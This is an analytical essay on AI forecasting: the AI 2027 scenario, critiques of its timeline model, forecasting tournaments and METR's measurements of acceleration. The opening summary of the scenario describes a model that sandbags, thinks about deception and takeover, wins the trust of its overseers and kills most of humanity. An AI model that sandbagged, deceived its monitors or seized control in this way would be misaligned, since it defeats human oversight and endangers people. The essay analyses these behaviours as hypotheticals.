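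Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to monitor its successor, Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo about their concerns, and a whistleblower leaks it in October. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

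### The two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the company and then of the government, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2028 each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and robot factories spread. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace under which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, kills most of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

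In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in dozens of outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English so that people can catch it plotting. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president has its American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the eventual superintelligence is aligned with the committee. Humanity survives, but a few officials and executives control the most powerful technology in history. *AI 2027* does not recommend this course, and its stated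 goal is predictive accuracy.

### A most likely year of 2027 and a later median

The first footnote on AI 2027's front page, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, explained that the scenario depicted "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, so the authors could write the scenario without thinking AGI would probably arrive by 2027.

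The most likely year and the median year differ when a forecast is skewed, as forecasts of new technology usually are. AGI could not arrive much earlier than 2027, but it could arrive decades later. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, with the other 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027.

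Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. One author recalled that by then it was too late to move the whole story back a year. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the central forecast, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a more prominent explanation to the front page.

### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The timeline model stops at the March 2027 milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Under this definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer.

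Their first method extends a trend METR had measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, which would take about 16 doublings. Jurkovic thought six working weeks would be enough, which would take about 10.

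METR had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but only 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They then ran the calculation thousands of times with different values to turn their uncertainty about each input into a range of dates.

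The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human score on it, then listed what such an AI would still lack. Lifland's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

- 18 for handling month-long projects
- 3 for large codebases
- 6 for working without ready-made tests
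- 1.4 for juggling several connected projects
- 1.7 for the specialized work of AI companies
- 6.9 for cost and speed
- 5.5 for anything he had overlooked

These add up to 42.5 months, though in the model, AI speeds up its own development and so crosses the gaps sooner. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
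|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 | 2027 | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment, including other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year to their model's date in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or put other goals ahead of superhuman coders. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real AI research, so nobody should have expected solving them to be enough. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for overlooked gaps, but nobody can say how long that allowance should be.

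### A trend that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The most disputed part of the first method is the assumption that doublings may get faster. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. These estimates exclude any help that AI gives to AI research.

If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for all future doublings is

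S = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + 0.9³T + …

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term:

0.9S = 0.9T + 0.9²T + 0.9³T + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.1S = T, so S = 10T. An unlimited number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is December 2028 if the count starts in March 2025. After n doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months have passed.

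| Doublings | 80% time horizon, in working time | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | about six weeks | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16.3 | 10 years | 73 | 36.9 |
| 20 | about 130 years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 134,000 years | 135 | 43.1 |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 45 |

The accelerating curve brings the date forward by about 16 months under Jurkovic's six-week requirement, and by three years, from the spring of 2031 to the spring of 2028, under Lifland's ten-year requirement. Although the two requirements differ by a factor of about 80, the resulting dates on the accelerating curve are less than eight months apart.

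The date when the curve reaches infinity depends on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each later doubling shortens. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the date would be September 2032. At 15%, it would be September 2027. At 10% but with METR's longer-run doubling time of seven months, it would be January 2031.

### From coder to superintelligence

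A separate takeoff forecast covers what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. Its multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, the discovery of better ways to build and train models. At a multiplier of 4, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which AI coders do not immediately increase. A multiplier of 4 therefore makes overall progress only 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times as fast; they describe the speedup as "roughly 2x".

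The scenario allows for bottlenecks. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think at about fifty times human speed, but together they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The fourfold speed-up from a superhuman coder is also lower than the median estimates that Lifland (8.5) and Jurkovic (5.5) used in their model. The scenario becomes extreme in the next six months, when the speed-up rises from fourfold to fiftyfold. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress takes about a week, and the company soon has a successor that is even better at AI research.

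The timeline model uses the same feedback on a smaller scale. AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025, and this factor grows until the superhuman coder arrives. This effect makes even the "exponential" version accelerate.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model and its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time, then at length that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

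titotal first objected to the choice of curve. Countless curves grow faster than an exponential, and the forecast gave little reason for choosing this one. titotal fitted two such curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The reply gave two arguments for expecting the trend to accelerate. First, an AI that was better than people at every kind of coding could finish any task a person could, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. Second, long projects depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks may require less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

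These are fair reasons to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but they do not show that the speedup would start in 2025 or proceed at 10% per doubling. Lifland himself expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months, and he judged the formula too aggressive at short horizons. He still thought he should have given acceleration a higher probability than his original 45%.

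The second objection was that the starting point hardly affects the result. If the initial time horizon is cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and nothing else changes, the accelerating curve still reaches infinity after 45 months. The nearly 36 doublings needed to get back to 15 minutes would take the first 44 months, and all the progress from 15 minutes to infinity would happen in the last month.

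The authors replied that nobody should change the starting point alone, because if doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. For the 15-nanosecond AI, the first doubling would then take about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example, but it implies that the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked, while the model let users set them separately. The reply also doesn't support the 10% figure, on which the real forecast depended.

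titotal also complained that the model treated guesses as certainties. It fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes and the acceleration at exactly 10%. Lifland had by then made the acceleration rate uncertain in a May 2025 update, which moved the median by only about a month. A much larger change came from modeling diminishing returns to software research more carefully. That added 13 months to the date from the time-horizon method.

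The most damaging test was to run the model backward, since a model of a steady process should roughly reproduce the past. When titotal did this, the accelerating version fitted METR's earlier measurements badly and implied that AI assistance in 2022 had made research slower than it would have been without AI.

The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant the extra speed from AI to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, it would be √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87, for a total speed of 1.87. The code instead applied the growth to the total speed, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave a halfway speed of √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Correcting the mistake delayed the median date by about nine months.

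With the mistake fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past data much better and the constant-doubling curve fits it worse. The authors admit in their reply that the good fit is largely luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. A dozen or so noisy measurements also can't show whether a model with many adjustable numbers is better than its rivals. The authors agreed with titotal that many different futures fit the same data.

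They also conceded that the RE-Bench section served little purpose, because it fitted a curve to past scores but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. They acknowledged that a graph they had shared widely was meant as a simplified illustration, in which each doubling was 15% faster, and did not come from the model. The graph also had its own coding mistake.

Corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

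They still rejected titotal's main conclusion, that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming it is far off. They argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as readers know how much of the result is intuition, but the original page did not make this clear. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

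### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025. It dropped RE-Bench but kept the accelerating time horizon, with a typical speed-up of 8% per doubling. It also forecast a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

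By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do, and people still disagree strongly about acceleration. The group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and came to favor uplift.

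In his simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

This version never reaches infinity, but its result depends on the starting speed-up. If the true speed-up in August 2026 had been only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030. The weak point is now the data, which come partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overrate how much AI helps them, and partly from the opinions of researchers Kokotajlo respects.

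All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. The group also made the model account for the time it takes to train a new AI after discovering a better algorithm, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. The group's own dates have moved both later and earlier since 2025.

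### A vivid story and a forecast

Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He thought the appendix made a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, but that the story's dramatic details made everything else seem more likely than it was. He compared its appeal to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

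Readers of *AI 2027* can easily make the same mistake. It is easier to imagine that China steals a model in February 2027 and AI later takes over than to imagine only that AI takes over, but the more detailed claim cannot be more likely.

Marcus also estimated the probability of the whole scenario. He assumed that it required eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which gives 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. This calculation is much weaker than his point about Linda. He invented the 5% figures and, like Nate Silver when estimating Trump's chance of nomination, ignored how one step makes the next more likely. The result also applies only to that exact sequence of events. By this method, any detailed forecast of the next five years would look almost impossible, even one that turned out to be right.

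Marcus's complaint about missing mechanisms is stronger. Agent-3 depends partly on a breakthrough that lets the AI think in a dense internal code instead of words, and he saw no reason to expect it on schedule. Companies can generate checkable practice problems in mathematics and coding, but he doubted they could do the same for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy.

The authors reply that a scenario can be useful without being probable. They compare their work to US military war games that simulate a Chinese attack on Taiwan. No real war would follow the script, but the players notice problems they would otherwise have missed. Specific predictions also let others check later who was right. The authors offered prizes for rival scenarios, and titotal entered one called "Slopworld".

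This is a good defense of writing the story, but a war game does not show how likely the war is. Readers have to rely on the timeline and takeoff models and on the authors' judgment to estimate how likely the story is.

### The dates and the catastrophe

When Kokotajlo later pushed back his forecasts, Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could "rest more easily". The NESS (2026), a skeptics' blog, considered the objection to the dates minor and asked whether adding 20 years to the scenario would make anyone feel much better. Marcus's earlier article had disputed both the dates and the danger. He argued that one late breakthrough would delay everything after it, and that machines might never develop the drives the story gives them.

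titotal's critique was almost entirely about dates, and so were the corrections. Suppose someone accepts the model's figures and thinks that a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 would have a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Lowering the chance of arrival from 55% to 30% cuts the risk by that route from 11% to 6%. The 20% stays where it was, and some of the probability removed from 2027 moves to later years, when a superhuman coder could still lead to catastrophe.

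That 20% could not come from the timeline model. Its inputs, such as task lengths, doubling times, costs and research speeds, don't measure whether an AI would be misaligned, whether its developers would notice, or whether it would kill anyone. For those steps, the scenario relies on the usual argument that training can produce unintended goals, and on the authors' judgment about how companies and governments would behave. The two endings share the same AI and the same dates up to October 2027, and two committee members changing their votes would switch one ending to the other.

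The takeoff forecast affects the danger indirectly. The committee has to decide within weeks because research is moving at fifty times its normal speed and DeepCent is two months behind. If the multiplier had risen over five years instead of six months, OpenBrain's researchers could have investigated Agent-4 for much longer before they had to trust its successor. A slower takeoff would give people more chances to avoid the "race" ending, even if the superhuman coder arrived on schedule.

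## Whose forecasts have been accurate

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted what AI would do by 2025 or 2026.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved. They covered subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, and four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. Progress on all four surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

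| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

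The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably have the same cause, faster AI progress than expected, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast. Some of their advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism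 about their own fields.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will do well on such questions until a disaster occurs, so its success is no reason to trust its forecasts about extinction.

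### The time-horizon forecasts

In spring 2026 the expert panel forecast the length of tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A further improvement of 13% by the end of the year would be enough to pass all three forecasts.

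The panel's figures almost exactly match METR's older trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours at the end of December. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, would give about 6.4 hours.

Panelists also estimated when AI would reach eight hours at 80% reliability. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Even the old seven-month trend, extended from April, would have reached that level in September 2027. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow sharply, and the superforecasters were less conservative than the experts on this question.

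In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had the same difficulty when she checked one of her own forecasts. In January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show that she had been wrong.

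The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required less improvement in AI than later growth of the same proportion. The scale is fairly regular above half an hour, so this unevenness does not explain the errors in the panel's forecasts.

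Most of these tasks have answers a computer can check, which is a larger limitation. METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would soon excel at coding but remain weak at choosing what to research would have a good record so far.

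### Todd's scorecard

The most wide-ranging comparison of forecasters comes from Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed about 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

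| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
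| When AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error is in the last row. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered that survey, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected this kind of progress in mathematics, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

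Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He often predicted that AI would improve at a pace halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He also misread how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test that AI mostly fails this year can be nearly solved soon afterwards.

He compares forecasts with results informally, one at a time and without a common scoring rule, and he chose which forecasts to include. Many of them concern test scores or revenue, where AI has done especially well. He also has an interest in the result, because it vindicates an article that critics had accused of repeating company hype. He does report that two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his stated range, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred.

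Todd rates the company leaders' forecasts most favorably. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. Taking three times as long as forecast may not be a small error, but it is much better than being wrong by decades. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. People who expected fast technical progress and slow economic change have therefore been more accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor now expect something close to that.

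### AI 2027 against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions from *AI 2027*. Their paper, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace, a change they had expected to take 13 months would take 20.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the rate in a central run of the original model, but at only two thirds of the rate in the mistaken graph that the group shared widely. The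 estimated effect of AI on AI research was well below the prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which can lead to generous scores, but they chose the lower of two averages. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging across individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. By September, the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted $38 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company that month, while Todd estimates Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

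In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. If it stays at 75%, the period would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The preferred forecast in February was later, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

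A scenario whose events have unfolded at three quarters of the predicted speed has still been more accurate than most forecasts made in 2025. But the part graded so far was easy to predict, because it covers the period in which AI improves much as it had been improving, before AI takes over AI research and before anything goes seriously wrong.

### How the authors changed their minds

At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. They moved their dates later during 2025, while they were correcting and replacing their model, and then earlier three times in 2026. The 2026 forecasts below are for the Automated Coder, except the last, which is for the superhuman AI researcher. That later milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

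| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 | The same |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time after METR improved its measurements and new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to four. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one working year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the whole revision.

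Forecasters should revise their dates after a year of surprising results, though critics sometimes treat changes like these as a sign that the forecasts are worthless. Revisions that always went in one direction would be more suspicious, since a forecaster who can foresee the next revision should make it immediately. Moving later and then earlier is consistent with an honest response to evidence, but revisions of a year or two in each direction also show that any one of these medians deserves little weight.

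The authors' stated ranges were wide enough to allow for this. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Three months later, he thought a more advanced milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

The main reason for the November revision was a study of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on internal models, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their access had some restrictions.

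METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an index, made by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores on the adapted index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

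That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, either of which could explain the lower figure.

Outsiders cannot settle whose forecasts have been accurate, because they have not seen most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment for the work. It also says that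 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing that evidence might not persuade every reader.

The estimate surprised people who had studied the question closely, which counts in its favor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI.) He adds that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump when Mythos arrived, and that the acceleration looks steady only when the unreleased models are included.

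It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches a simple calculation: if speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4.

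If AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.7, it is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although in February the forecasters had listed it among the things running behind. Their August model did not predict it either. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the 80%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic had increased its experiment compute at twice the usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would have had good reason to do this, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

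Tadepalli also distrusts what employees report about themselves. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast, though METR treated this only as very loose evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to keep using the best AI instead of an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. He thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

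His point about experiments is good, and it makes 1.7 seem to be in the upper part of a plausible range rather than the middle. Even if some of the gain came from experimental compute, AI would still have a real effect on the pace of research, larger than most people had forecast a year earlier.

### The November dates

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgment gives July or September 2027, extending employees' reports of how much they have sped up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date when the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

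Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company, and some on the same employees' opinions.

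Nine days after the update, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If these experts were also relying on METR's report, their opinions about it add no new evidence. The expert panel gave its median dates for AGI, 2050 and 2047, in the spring and used a stricter definition than many people do, so the dates don't show how the panel would respond to any of this.

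### Accuracy about speed and beliefs about danger

Forecasts of slow progress in AI's abilities have done badly since 2022, especially in mathematics and coding. The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to test whether such errors also cast doubt on a person's forecasts of extinction. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

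The test covered all 38 questions. A ranking based only on the AI questions might differ, but four test results are too few to rank anyone reliably. Superforecasters expect the world to change less than theories predict, and this habit arguably produced their forecasts about both AI's abilities and extinction. It led them to underestimate AI's abilities but worked better on climate technology, so its failures in one field do not show that it fails on extinction.

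Fast AI progress is weaker evidence against the skeptics in the 2023 debate than their reputation suggests, because they already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If AI reaches that level earlier, they should raise their estimates of the risk somewhat, but the timing doesn't show whether AI will try to harm anyone or could succeed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The low-risk judgment applies to those particular models, and their successors could be much more dangerous.

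Most of the questions due to resolve soon are again about speed. In 2030, for example, the tournament will check whether Bostrom says that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Fewer forecasts of danger have short deadlines, and an uneventful year is only weak evidence against them. Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to misaligned AI ending normal life within a year. If that doesn't happen, a skeptic who gave it 0.1% will have assigned 99.9% to the actual outcome and Shlegeris 80%, a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Marcus Williams reportedly forecast a 70% chance of extinction within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. If that condition held and three years passed without extinction, the result would favor a skeptic who had given extinction 0.1% by more than three to one.

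## How skeptics and proponents weigh AI 2027

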